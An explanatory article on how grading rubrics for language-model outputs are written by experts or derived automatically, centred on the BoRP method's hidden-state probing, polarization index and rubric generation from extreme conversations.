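# Deriving grading rubrics from a model's most extreme outputs instead of from experts

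## What a grading rubric is and how experts write one

A grading rubric is a written standard for judging work that has no single correct answer. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and developers of language models now use them to grade what their systems write and, increasingly, to train those systems. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that a grader can check independently of one another. Experts in the subject usually write the criteria, which takes a lot of their time. To save that time, a strong language model can instead be shown a system's most extreme outputs and asked to work out what separates good from bad. A method called BoRP does this with conversations. Whether such rubrics can replace those of experts depends partly on how experts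 write them and how well that works.

### Two forms, and a score

A computer can check a sum against an answer key or run a program against tests, but there is no comparable check for a reply to a patient whose headache won't go away. Two careful doctors may grade the same reply differently because one looks at its accuracy and the other at the questions it failed to ask, and a mark of 6 out of 10 doesn't show either reason. Language models also grade worse without criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models acting as judges pairs of medical answers, one that practitioners had approved and one that the researchers had altered to make it worse. Judges of every size scored the approved answer higher more often when they had a rubric for the question, and the smallest judges improved the most.

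Rubrics come in two main forms. One is a scale, typically from 1 to 5, with a description for each level. On a scale for handling emergencies, a 5 might mean that the answer sends the patient to hospital in its first sentence, a 3 that this advice comes late, and a 1 that the answer reassures a patient who is in danger. The other form is a weighted checklist. Each criterion is a small yes-or-no matter, such as whether the answer mentions fluids, and carries points according to its importance. The basic score for a checklist is

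score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights).

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case that shows the arithmetic. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient has a joint bleed that won't stop, and that blood pressure is still falling after a dose of clotting factor. The model's answer recommends fluids and more clotting factor, but includes no dose and no instruction to call for help.

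| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the clinician to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No |
| Fails to direct the clinician to emergency help | −10 | Yes |

On the three positive criteria alone, the answer earns 7 of 25 points, or 0.28. The fourth row is a penalty, so marking it "met" subtracts 10 points. HealthBench, the medical benchmark this case comes from, deducts penalties from the points earned but leaves them out of the points available. That gives (7 − 10) ÷ 25 = −0.12, which is raised to 0 because scores must fall between 0 and 1. The answer loses out twice for one omission, because the rubric's writer rewarded the call for help and also penalised its absence. Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative numbers by wording each pitfall criterion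 as something the answer avoids. They give these criteria a weight of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones.

### How a judge applies a rubric

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, sets out a standard procedure for checklists. The judge receives the question, the answer and one criterion, and returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" with a sentence or two of explanation. The software repeats this for every criterion and adds up the results. Separate calls cost more, but they reduce the risk that a good impression on one criterion affects the verdict on the next. The alternative is to give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues got their best training results that way, though it makes it harder to see why an answer got its score.

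To find out whether a judge is any good, researchers compare its marks with those of people on the same answers. The usual statistics can disagree badly. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line, and Spearman's correlation looks only at whether they put the answers in the same order. Neither changes if a judge adds two points to everything. Krippendorff's alpha does change, because it depends on the gaps between the marks themselves:

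alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Suppose an expert gives three answers the marks 1, 2 and 3, and a judge gives the same answers 3, 4 and 5. The judge matches the expert's order and spacing exactly, so both correlations equal 1, but every mark is two points too high. The version of alpha for numerical scales squares the gaps, which makes the observed disagreement 4. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared gap between all pairs of the six pooled marks, which is also 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/4 = 0, no better than chance. This judge would work well for picking the better of two models but would be useless for deciding whether an answer is good enough to send to a patient.

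Milder versions of the same fault occur in practice. Rao and Callison-Burch used Gemini-3-Flash to judge 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference marks. Its ranking was strong, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81, but its scores averaged 0.17 too high on a 0-to-1 scale. On the four criteria with graded levels, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level at least 85% of the time.

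For met-or-unmet verdicts, researchers often report macro-F1 instead. This is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "unmet", each of which balances false alarms against misses. A judge therefore can't score well by calling everything met.

### HealthBench: what physicians wrote and how far they agree

HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, is a large-scale example of rubrics written by experts. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that the model under test must answer. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports 48,562 distinct criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Physicians wrote each criterion for a specific conversation and gave it between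 −10 and +10 points. A judge model, GPT-4.1 in the original set-up, decides which criteria an answer meets, without seeing their point values.

Physicians also judged whether answers met the criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Most cases had two graders, who disagreed on 22.5% of them. By HealthBench's own calculation, agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and models. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians roughly as well as they agreed with each other, with a macro-F1 of 0.709. These checks covered only 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across many conversations. Agreement could well be lower on the tens of thousands of criteria written for a single conversation.

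Whether the physicians disagree depends almost entirely on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. The choice of criterion explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, which suggests that wording the criteria more carefully would help only a little. The physicians also rarely disagree because some are stricter than others, since the identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

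Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagree about borderline ones. Part of this follows from their method, because they measured an answer's quality by the same verdicts that define disagreement. The pattern was weaker but still present when they left out the verdict in question. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark on which two separate groups of physicians graded the same answers, is consistent with this. Its hard cases were often answers that sounded plausible but didn't state an emergency threshold or a follow-up plan. If this is right, a rubric derived from the most extreme answers starts with cases where experts would already agree, and it may not help much with the borderline cases where they need help.

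The main resource this process requires is physicians' time. The criteria average about 185 for each of the 262 physicians, not counting the work of checking them. Each rubric fits one conversation, so a new question needs new criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinicians' own queries, which also has physician-developed rubrics for each case but includes only 525 cases.

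Experts' weights aren't self-explanatory, either. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted each point without a transparent rationale for ranking one above another or a formal link to the medical evidence. GAPS is a rival benchmark that generates its rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines, so its authors have an interest in making this objection. It still seems fair, because nothing in the haemophilia rubric explains why a specific dose deserves eight points and fluids seven.

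### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave reasons to doubt that experts know their criteria before they grade, which all of the above assumes. They built EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria, the user marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and the software keeps the automatic checks that best match those marks. Nine industry practitioners tried it, nearly all on a prompt that extracts entity names from 100 tweets.

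The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they had to grade some outputs to find their criteria. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes criteria drift. Five of the nine participants added criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, required extracted entities to be proper nouns and at first failed any output with a single exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another couldn't decide whether a name taken from a hashtag should count, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

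A study of nine people, in sessions of about an hour on a task that the researchers supplied, can show that drift happens but not how large it is. Later studies have found drift in other settings. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes similar shifts among both domain experts and lay users, but leaves open whether people who revise their criteria understand the task better or are fitting the criteria to the outputs in front of them.

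Raters' standards may also shift with time alone. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers tuned a system that generates research ideas to one wave of human ratings, then collected a second wave to check whether the improvement was real or an artefact of criteria that had since shifted. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) had users re-rate 71 of 182 conversations with language models about 44 hours after their first ratings. Only trust ratings changed significantly, mostly downwards, and some users had changed their minds after acting on the advice, for instance by cooking a recipe. The evidence is weak (p = 0.045, with most conversations never re-rated), but it is plausible that people revise their judgments after trying the advice.

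Drift is a good reason to look at outputs before writing a rubric, and a method that extracts criteria from examples does this. But the worry about overfitting applies equally to such a method, because criteria inferred from a few dozen outputs may describe little beyond those outputs.

### Critical incidents

Human rubric writers began from extreme cases long before language models existed. During the Second World War, the American psychologist John Flanagan wanted to know what effective pilots did, but found the existing descriptions too vague to use for selection or training. According to Woolsey (1986), in *The Critical Incident Technique*, he asked combat veterans for specific incidents that had significantly helped or harmed their mission, then sorted the reports into a list of what the task required. *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954) later formalised the method, which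 admits only behaviour that someone observed directly and that had a marked effect on the outcome. A study may need as few as 100 incidents or as many as 4,000, and the researcher can stop once another 100 add only two or three new kinds of behaviour. Flanagan conceded that the sorting takes "insight, experience, and judgment" and can't be fully objective.

Medicine adopted the technique early. *The "Critical Incidents" Technique Applied to Medical Education* reports on interviews with 24 practising physicians, who supplied 223 usable incidents of good or bad medicine. The National Board, which examined young American doctors, later faced a larger problem because its bedside examination was unreliable and no precise definition of clinical competence existed. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Clemans Flanagan*, Flanagan's institute built a definition from several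 thousand reports in which senior physicians described effective and ineffective practice, then designed a new test around it.

In 1963, Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall developed a way to build behaviourally anchored rating scales from incidents, so that each level has a concrete example of conduct instead of a word like "satisfactory". Developers collect incidents and sort them into dimensions of performance. A second group of experts then sorts the same incidents without knowing how they were first sorted, and the developers discard those that this group can't reliably place. Experts rate how effective the conduct in each remaining incident is, and the incidents they rate similarly become the anchors.

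*The Development of Performance Evaluation Scales for First-Level Army Civilian Supervisors* (Sadacca, Kralj and colleagues, 1994) shows how much work it takes for experts to write rating scales. Ninety-three supervisors attended four-hour workshops, about 370 person-hours, and wrote up 841 incidents. Three psychologists drafted the categories, and further groups of supervisors re-sorted and rated the incidents, which produced 13 trial scales. Besides incidents of effective and ineffective performance, the workshop leaders asked for incidents of average performance, which are needed to define the middle of a scale.

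The format took a lot of work to develop and was less useful than its inventors might have hoped. Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis reviewed it in 1975 and concluded that its strength may lie more in the dimensions the process gathers than in the behavioural anchors. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed in One Setting and Used in Another* compared a borrowed scale with a simpler numerical one. Raters agreed with each other slightly better on the borrowed scale, but they marked more leniently and had more trouble telling good performers from poor ones. The study attributed these problems either to the raters having taken no part in building the scale or to some of the anchors not fitting the new workplace.

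## How a rubric is extracted from extreme conversations

Flanagan's researchers relied on people to recognize and remember extreme incidents. BoRP (Bootstrapped Regression Probing) uses a language model for this instead. In *BoRP*, Sun, Zhang and Wu (2026) present the method, which they developed at Alibaba to measure how satisfied users are with an open-ended chat assistant. The usual measures are poor because few users leave a rating, a long session can mean that the user is absorbed or confused, and figures on who returns the following week arrive too late to guide quick changes.

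A deployed assistant, which Sun and colleagues don't name, produces the conversations. A small open model, either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B (8 or 14 billion parameters), ranks them from worst to best. A much larger teacher model, Qwen3-Max, receives a few conversations from each end of the ranking and writes the rubric. The small model then uses the rubric to score new conversations. This division keeps costs down because the expensive model only has to write the rubric once.

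### Blind probing

The small model first ranks conversations without a rubric, using whatever general sense of quality it picked up in training. Sun and colleagues call this blind probing. They use the model's hidden state, the vector of numbers it computes internally at a given word and layer (5,120 numbers in Qwen3-14B and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B). They don't ask the model for a score from 1 to 5 because, they argue, small models tend to avoid extreme scores, and a search for extremes fails if nearly everything gets a 3. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives some reason to expect hidden states to work. On several reasoning benchmarks, the hidden states of small models contained strong signals about the quality of an answer even though the judgments the models wrote were poor.

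The software places a conversation in a prompt that asks how far the user's words or behaviour express approval of the assistant's response, and requests a one-word verdict. It then supplies the verdict itself, once as "Excellent" and once as "Terrible". It runs the model on both versions, saves the hidden state of the final word at the last layer, and subtracts:

v = h(conversation + "Excellent") − h(conversation + "Terrible")

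The resulting difference vector, v, shows how the hidden state changes when one ending replaces the other. The model never has to choose between the two words.

Subtracting one version's hidden state from the other's removes what the two versions share. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains this by treating each hidden state as a sum of features. Both versions contain the same conversation, so features such as its topic and language should cancel, leaving only those that depend on the ending. Suppose a hidden state had three numbers instead of 5,120. Subtracting (40, 2, 3) from (40, 7, 3) would leave (0, 5, 0), removing the large first number, which might reflect that the conversation is about cooking. Real hidden states don't cancel so neatly. The gap between "Excellent" and "Terrible"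 may be wider after a chat about cooking than after one about tax, and Sun and colleagues warn that leftover differences in topic can obscure the signal about satisfaction.

The technique goes back to *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, in which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what a model represents as true without relying on what it writes. They completed yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" with both answers and compared the hidden states. Averaged over five models, a probe trained without being told which answers were correct got 71.2% of the questions right, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. A probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%. Maiya and colleagues later applied the idea to judging text, and their probes trained without labels agreed with human preferences better than prompted judgments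 did in all but one of the cases they tested. Hidden states are therefore informative without labels, but labels help a lot, and BoRP uses them later.

A probe trained without labels may also pick up a feature its designers didn't intend. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that a probe could sort into positive and negative. Two standard methods then sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the researchers inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods recovered her opinion instead of the reviewer's. The researchers concluded that such methods find whichever feature is most prominent.

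BoRP doesn't use those methods, so the result doesn't directly apply to it. If the same effect occurs, it may even help when the aim is to measure approval, since the most prominent opinion in a chat log is often the user's own. But it would be a problem for a dimension such as factual accuracy, because a wrong answer that received warm thanks could easily end up among the best cases.

The probing is also only partly blind. The model has no rubric, but someone has already decided that approval is what matters and written a question about it.

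### The polarization index

Next, the software turns each difference vector into a single number so that it can pick out the extremes. Sun and colleagues derived the formula from a validation set of conversations that already had satisfaction scores. They don't state who gave the scores, but presumably people did, as for the paper's main dataset. In the validation set, the length of the difference vector rose step by step with satisfaction. Its distance from the centroid, the average of all the difference vectors, followed a U shape, with very high-scoring and very low-scoring conversations far out and middling ones close in.

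Neither measure would be enough alone. Distance separates extreme conversations from ordinary ones but puts delighted and furious users in the same group. Length tells those two apart, but a vector may be a little long or short for reasons that have nothing to do with satisfaction. The polarization index multiplies them:

PI = Z(length of v) × Z(Manhattan distance from v to the centroid)

Z is the z-score, the number of standard deviations a value lies above or below the average. Length is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute gaps in each of the 5,120 positions. Sun and colleagues chose it for robustness, because squaring the gaps would let a few very large ones dominate the total.

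When a conversation is far from the centroid, the z-score of its distance is positive and sets the size of the index. The z-score of its vector's length sets the sign, which is positive if the vector is longer than average and negative if it is shorter. Satisfied users should therefore rank at the top and dissatisfied users at the bottom, with everyone else near zero. The software then samples conversations from both ends of the ranking. Sun and colleagues estimate that this makes the search for informative conversations roughly ten times more efficient.

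The paper reports the two patterns but doesn't explain why length should track satisfaction. The choice of words may explain it. Every difference vector contains a constant part, which is whatever separates "Excellent" from "Terrible" regardless of the conversation. Suppose this part has a length of 10, and the conversation adds as much as 2 in the same direction when the user is delighted or subtracts as much as 2 when the user is furious. Lengths then rise with satisfaction from 8 to 12. The average vector has a length of 10, so the distance from it is 2 at either extreme and 0 in the middle, which produces the U-shaped pattern.

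If this is right, the index relies on the effect of the ending word, which Burns and colleagues had earlier tried to remove by subtracting the average hidden state for each ending. Doing the same in BoRP would move the centroid to zero, so a vector's length would be its distance from the centroid. Delighted and furious users would both get long vectors, and the index would no longer separate them.

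The explanation also suggests that with another model, pair of words or dimension, satisfied users might produce the shorter vectors. The teacher would then receive the good and bad groups with their labels swapped. Burns and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Their probe could split answers into two sets but couldn't identify which set was true, so for simplicity they used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on the test set. In BoRP, anyone who read a few of the selected conversations would probably notice a swap.

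The figures below show how the formula behaves in four cases. They are made up and are not data from Sun and colleagues.

| Conversation | Z(length) | Z(distance) | PI | Where it lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long vector, far from the centroid | +2 | +1.5 | +3 | High group |
| B: short vector, far from the centroid | −1.5 | +2 | −3 | Low group |
| C: average length, close to the centroid | +0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | Neither |
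| D: short vector, close to the centroid | −2 | −1 | +2 | High group |

The index handles the first three conversations as intended. Conversation D has an unusually short vector, which suggests dissatisfaction, and is closer to the centroid than most, which makes it typical. It belongs in the low group or in neither, but its two z-scores are both negative, so their product is positive and the index puts it in the high group. The opposite error also occurs. A long vector close to the centroid, with z-scores of +2 and −1, gets −2 and ends up in the low group.

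People who build composite indicators, such as indices of national development, know this problem well. Mazziotta (2024), in slides comparing ways to put different measures on a common scale, lists negative values as the drawback of z-scores. Caperna (2023), in *Aggregation methods*, a European Commission training course, defines the geometric mean, which multiplies its components, only for positive numbers. With positive numbers, multiplication is a sensible way to require that a case do well on both measures. In Caperna's example, an option that scores 9 for safety and 2 for taste has a higher ordinary average than one that scores 5 on both (5.5 against 5), but a lower geometric mean (4.2 against 5). When scores can be negative, two negative scores multiply to a positive number, so doing badly on both measures looks the same as doing well on both.

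How often this happens in BoRP is hard to guess. If conversations differed only in satisfaction, a case like D would be impossible, because a vector two standard deviations shorter than average would also lie unusually far from the centroid. Only mild errors could occur: assuming a normal distribution, a vector half a standard deviation shorter than average would get an index of about +0.25, far from the top. But real conversations also differ in topic, language and length, which all add to the distance. A conversation that is typical in those respects can therefore lie closer to the centroid than most, even though its vector is short.

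Whether D would reach the teacher also depends on the number of conversations in the pool. In a large pool, many genuine extremes should score well above +2. Sun and colleagues' plot of the index shows extreme scores moving out towards its two ends, so errors of this kind can't be overwhelming it. But they don't report a guard against these errors or how often they occur, and even one could matter when the teacher works from so few examples. An easy guard would be to discard every conversation that lies closer to the centroid than average before ranking the rest. In the table, that would remove C and D and keep A and B.

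### From extreme cases to a rubric

Sun and colleagues call the next step inverse generation, because the teacher, Qwen3-Max, works backwards from examples to the standard that might have produced their scores. They give it three conversations from the high end, presented as examples of 5 points, and three from the low end, presented as examples of 1 point. They also give it the name of the dimension and tell it that the person asking can't explain the standard.

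The instructions then require Qwen3-Max to find what the high cases have in common, what the low cases have in common, and which features differ between the two groups, such as logical structure, specific wording, depth of information, formatting and tone. Qwen3-Max must also work out what the middle of the scale should look like. The draft it returns contains a one-sentence definition, a description of each level from 1 to 5 with "signal features" to look for, and a list of high and low indicators.

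Levels 2, 3 and 4 are guesses because Qwen3-Max, unlike the psychologists who built the army's rating scales, gets no average cases to work from. It has to "interpolate the middle ground between the two extremes", in the words of the prompt. This may be harmless for a dimension that varies smoothly, such as wordiness, but it is riskier where a middling answer can have faults that neither extreme has.

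Six conversations are also a small sample. If all three low cases happened to involve broken Python code, the draft might define a bad response as one with broken Python code. Sun and colleagues therefore have the teacher write three drafts, each from a separate set of six conversations, which makes eighteen in total if none appears twice. They then use another prompt to merge the drafts. The merged rubric must keep features that appear in several drafts, drop one-sided descriptions, and set clear boundaries between neighbouring levels.

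The fusion prompt also requires the final rubric to avoid specific scenarios unless the dimension itself concerns one. For example, "Python code execution error" should become something like "Output contains factual errors or is non-executable". Fusion partly addresses the concern about overfitting raised by criteria drift, since a quirk of one set of cases is unlikely to appear in the other two. It can't correct a mistake that all three drafts share. If the index systematically favours chats in which users write long messages, every draft will probably list long messages as a sign of quality, and fusion will then keep that feature as a core one.

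Abstraction also removes useful detail. It produces a single rubric for all conversations, but the haemophilia rubric was useful because it was specific. Under BoRP's fusion rules, the haemophilia rubric's criteria on dosage and on calling for help might become "gives actionable detail" and "puts urgent information first". A judge would then have to determine which details are missing and what is urgent without the knowledge that the physicians had written down.

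The rubric that Sun and colleagues publish for "user acceptance" shows what comes out:

| Score | What the rubric looks for |
|---|---|
| 5 | Clear praise or thanks |
| 4 | The user builds on the answer with a related question or another similar task, or ends up satisfied after a poor start |
| 3 | No clear reaction, or a jump to an unrelated topic |
| 2 | The user corrects the assistant, repeats the question or turns negative after a good start |
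| 1 | Insults, sarcasm or outright rejection |

All five levels of the rubric describe the user. This fits the blind-probing prompt, which concerns the user's approval, but not the drafting prompt, which instructs the teacher to assess the assistant's last response. The teacher may have focused on users because the mined conversations differed most visibly in how users behaved. People may also have edited the rubric. Sun and colleagues describe the machine-written version as a starting point that operations teams can adjust, for instance to penalise conversations in which the assistant keeps repeating an error, and the published version doesn't quite follow the layout the fusion prompt requires.

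Either way, the rubric measures user satisfaction, which can differ from an expert's judgment of the answer. If the clinician in the haemophilia case had replied "Awesome, thank you very much", the conversation would have earned a 5, although the answer scored 0 on the physicians' criteria. Such a rubric may be acceptable for a company that wants to know whether its users are happy, but it can't replace a medical one.

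### Scoring new conversations

Once the rubric is finished, the software repeats the contrast with a new prompt that contains the conversation, the name of the dimension and the full rubric, and asks for a score from 1 to 5. The two endings are now "5" and "1" instead of "Excellent" and "Terrible". The resulting difference vector should reflect the rubric's distinctions, such as Sun and colleagues' example of a polite refusal versus a rude one.

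The mismatch between user and assistant remains in the prompt. Under the prompt, the score is for the assistant's final response only, but the prompt's rule for user behaviour that fits several levels is that a good ending should mean a high score and a bad ending a low one. If the log stops at the assistant's final response, it doesn't include the user's reaction to it, so the score must rest mostly on how the user reacted to the earlier responses.

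The method runs a model twice on every conversation, but the order of the prompt keeps the extra computation small. The conversation comes before the rubric, so the software can process it once, store the intermediate results and reuse them for both endings and for any number of other rubrics. The software also cuts the middle out of very long conversations. Sun and colleagues report that this saves about 64% of the initial processing without loss of accuracy.

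Turning a difference vector into a score takes labelled examples. Qwen3-Max scores a small set of conversations with the rubric, and human experts then check and correct its scores. Sun and colleagues report agreement among the annotators of more than 0.90, which is very high but probably overstates how clear the rubric is, because experts who start from the same proposed score tend to agree more than experts who start from nothing. The paper's conclusion that BoRP reaches expert-level fidelity "without human intervention" is also hard to reconcile with this process. People didn't write the rubric, but they chose the dimension, most likely supplied the scores that revealed the pattern behind the index, and corrected the labels from which the scorer learned.

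Most production conversations are middling, so a scorer trained on a random sample could do fairly well by always predicting a near-average score. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues drop many of the conversations near the centroid from the training set and repeat some of those far from it. When they skipped this step, agreement with the experts fell sharply.

They then fit the scorer with partial least squares regression. Its inputs are the difference vector, its length and its distance from the centroid, which makes 5,122 numbers per conversation for Qwen3-14B. Ordinary regression would need a separate coefficient for each of these. With fewer labelled conversations than coefficients, it could match the training scores perfectly and still be useless on new ones. Partial least squares first condenses the inputs into a few components, five in BoRP, and predicts the score from those:

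score = b₀ + b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + b₃t₃ + b₄t₄ + b₅t₅

Each t is a weighted sum of the 5,122 inputs. For t₁, each input's weight is proportional to its covariance with the experts' scores, so an input that rises and falls with satisfaction gets a large weight and an unrelated one gets almost none. The procedure then removes what t₁ accounts for and builds t₂ from the remainder in the same way, and so on up to t₅. Principal component analysis, a more familiar way to condense data, ignores the scores and finds the directions in which the conversations differ most. If they differ mainly in being about coding or cooking, its first component will separate those topics. Sun and colleagues tried using it instead, and it did much worse.

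The method also trains a second scorer on layer 15, a middle layer of the model, and compares its score with the one from the last layer. A large gap suggests that the score may be wrong, and a person can then review the conversation. On a public dataset, errors grew with the gap.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support for scoring from hidden states. Xie and colleagues tested how well models from the same Qwen3 family judged whether answers to science questions met individual criteria, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. Qwen3-8B's written verdicts reached a macro-F1 of 0.609, while a probe on its hidden states reached 0.864. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.443 and 0.835. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, but fine-tuning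 Qwen3-8B on such verdicts raised the score of its written judgments only to 0.642. On a second, more uniform set of questions, the 8B model's written verdicts were nearly as accurate as the probe.

A probe can predict rubric scores well even if the model doesn't apply the rubric criterion by criterion. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, examined 25 small language models on 75 English writing samples from a Taiwanese university test. On the longer tasks, they could predict the human scores from the models' hidden states and find partly separate directions for criteria such as grammar and vocabulary. To test whether those directions worked as separate controls, they took text with damaged grammar, pushed the hidden state along the grammar direction, and measured how far the model's score moved. Pushing along the direction for a different criterion moved the score almost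 as much. The difference was only about 2% of the effect, so the models seemed to have one general control for good writing.

The study used a small sample of texts and base models, which lack the chat training that BoRP's models have had. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a more detailed rubric in the prompt makes the small model weigh each detail. The added detail may only sharpen an overall impression. That would be enough for BoRP, which needs only one number per conversation, but an operations team that adds a rule about repeated errors can't assume the scorer will apply it. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric out of the scoring prompt. It uses a machine-written rubric only to produce training scores on five dimensions, and its probes then score new answers from the request and the answer alone.

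## Other ways to have a model write criteria from examples

BoRP's teacher model reads conversations about different subjects, so it has to separate differences in quality from differences in subject. Most other methods avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same request. If two answers are both about a child's rash, the subject can't explain why one is better. But the resulting rubric usually fits only that request, as HealthBench's rubrics do.

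A model can also write criteria without seeing any answers. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses this method as a baseline. The model reads the request, notes what a strong answer should cover and how answers are likely to fail, and writes four to seven criteria, each a single question about the answer. This takes little work, but the model has to guess how real answers differ. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that a rubric written this way can make a judge less accurate than no rubric at all. According to *RubricHub* (2026), other automatic methods either extract criteria from documents that people wrote, such as academic surveys, or infer them from preferences between answers.

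### Better and worse answers to the same request

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a language model a request and two answers, labeled better and worse, and have it write criteria that explain the preference. Some criteria are hard rules taken directly from the request. Others are principles, which describe qualities the request doesn't state. If someone asks for a 100-word apology to a customer, a hard rule might be that the letter stays within 100 words, and a principle might be that it accepts blame without making excuses.

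The labels come from several sources. Liu, Xu and colleagues took the highest- and lowest-scored answers to each request in UltraFeedback, a large public collection with several scored answers per request. These answers are extreme only relative to the few others for the same request. For instruction-following tasks, the better answer was one that passed every automatic check. For science and medical questions, several small open models wrote answers, and two reward models, trained to predict what people prefer, picked the best and worst. No physician chose between the medical answers, so a medical rubric in this collection describes what the reward models scored highly.

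The same language model then checks its own rubric. It reads the rubric and both answers, this time without the labels, and picks the better answer. The rubric is kept only if the pick matches the label. This removes rubrics that favor the worse answer, but the check is weak. A judge that picked at random would let half of all rubrics through, and a capable judge may find the better answer without using the rubric. A stricter check would run the judge several times with and without the rubric, and keep the rubric only if it helped.

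Finally, Liu, Xu and colleagues train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the surviving rubrics so that it can write a rubric from a new request alone, without example answers.

Wang and colleagues, whose probes score answers on five dimensions, built the rubric behind those dimensions from 70 preference pairs. GPT-6.1-Sol wrote a rubric for each pair, and a much weaker model, Qwen3-8B, used it to rank the two answers, which were shown in random order without the preference label. Using a separate judge is an improvement, because the rubric has to make sense to a model that didn't write it. But when the judge got the ranking wrong, GPT-6.1-Sol could revise the rubric and try again, up to ten times. In the end 68 of the 70 rubrics passed, but this is weak evidence that they were good, because a judge guessing at random would have passed 99.9% of rubrics within ten attempts.

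Wang and colleagues turned 68 narrow rubrics into a general one. They removed duplicates and built a set by repeatedly adding the rubric that most increased its variety, until the gains became negligible. GPT-6.1-Sol then rewrote the 29 selected rubrics as 25 criteria for use with any request. These criteria are as general as BoRP's rubric, but they come from comparisons between responses to the same request.

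Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, argue that models write too many criteria when they write them in a single step. Most rubrics in the existing datasets they examined had at least seven criteria. When they deleted a few at random and retrained a reward model on the rest, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points. They concluded that many of the criteria were redundant. But accuracy was about 96% before the deletions, so the test may have been easy enough that the model did not need the criteria much.

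CDRRM adds a step before the criteria are written, in which a model profiles each answer separately. The model chooses the dimensions that matter for the request from a list that includes instruction following, logical consistency and safety. For each dimension, it writes a short analysis and must quote both the requirement in the request and the relevant passage in the answer. If the request rules out Python code and the answer contains some, the profile quotes the rule and the code. A teacher model, Qwen3-235B, then reads both profiles and writes a short rubric that best explains the difference between them. The rubric goes through the same kind of check as in OpenRubrics. Liu, Yan and colleagues also took their pairs from OpenRubrics and trained their rubric writer on only about 3,000 of them.

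The quotations make it harder for the model to invent a fault, but they don't establish that the fault decided the preference. The CDRRM paper calls the differences it finds causal, which is too strong. Suppose the better answer is also longer. A criterion that rewards thoroughness will then reproduce the preference, and the rubric will pass, whether or not length influenced the preference.

### Stronger and weaker models

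Preference labels take time to collect, and a new request may not have any. In their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, Shen and colleagues instead assume that a strong model's answers are usually better than a weak model's. A language model first reads the request and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria. A judge then checks which answers meet each criterion.

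If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, it counts as too broad, and the model splits it into narrower ones. For example, "mentions side effects" might become "names the side effects that need urgent care" and "explains how common they are". Shen and colleagues compare this to a doctor whose patient tests positive for inflammation. Infection, autoimmune disease and cancer can all cause inflammation, so the doctor orders more specific tests.

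After each round of splitting, one filter removes any criterion that favours answers by Llama3-8B, a small model, over answers by GPT-4o. Another removes criteria that largely overlap with existing ones. The process stops once the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

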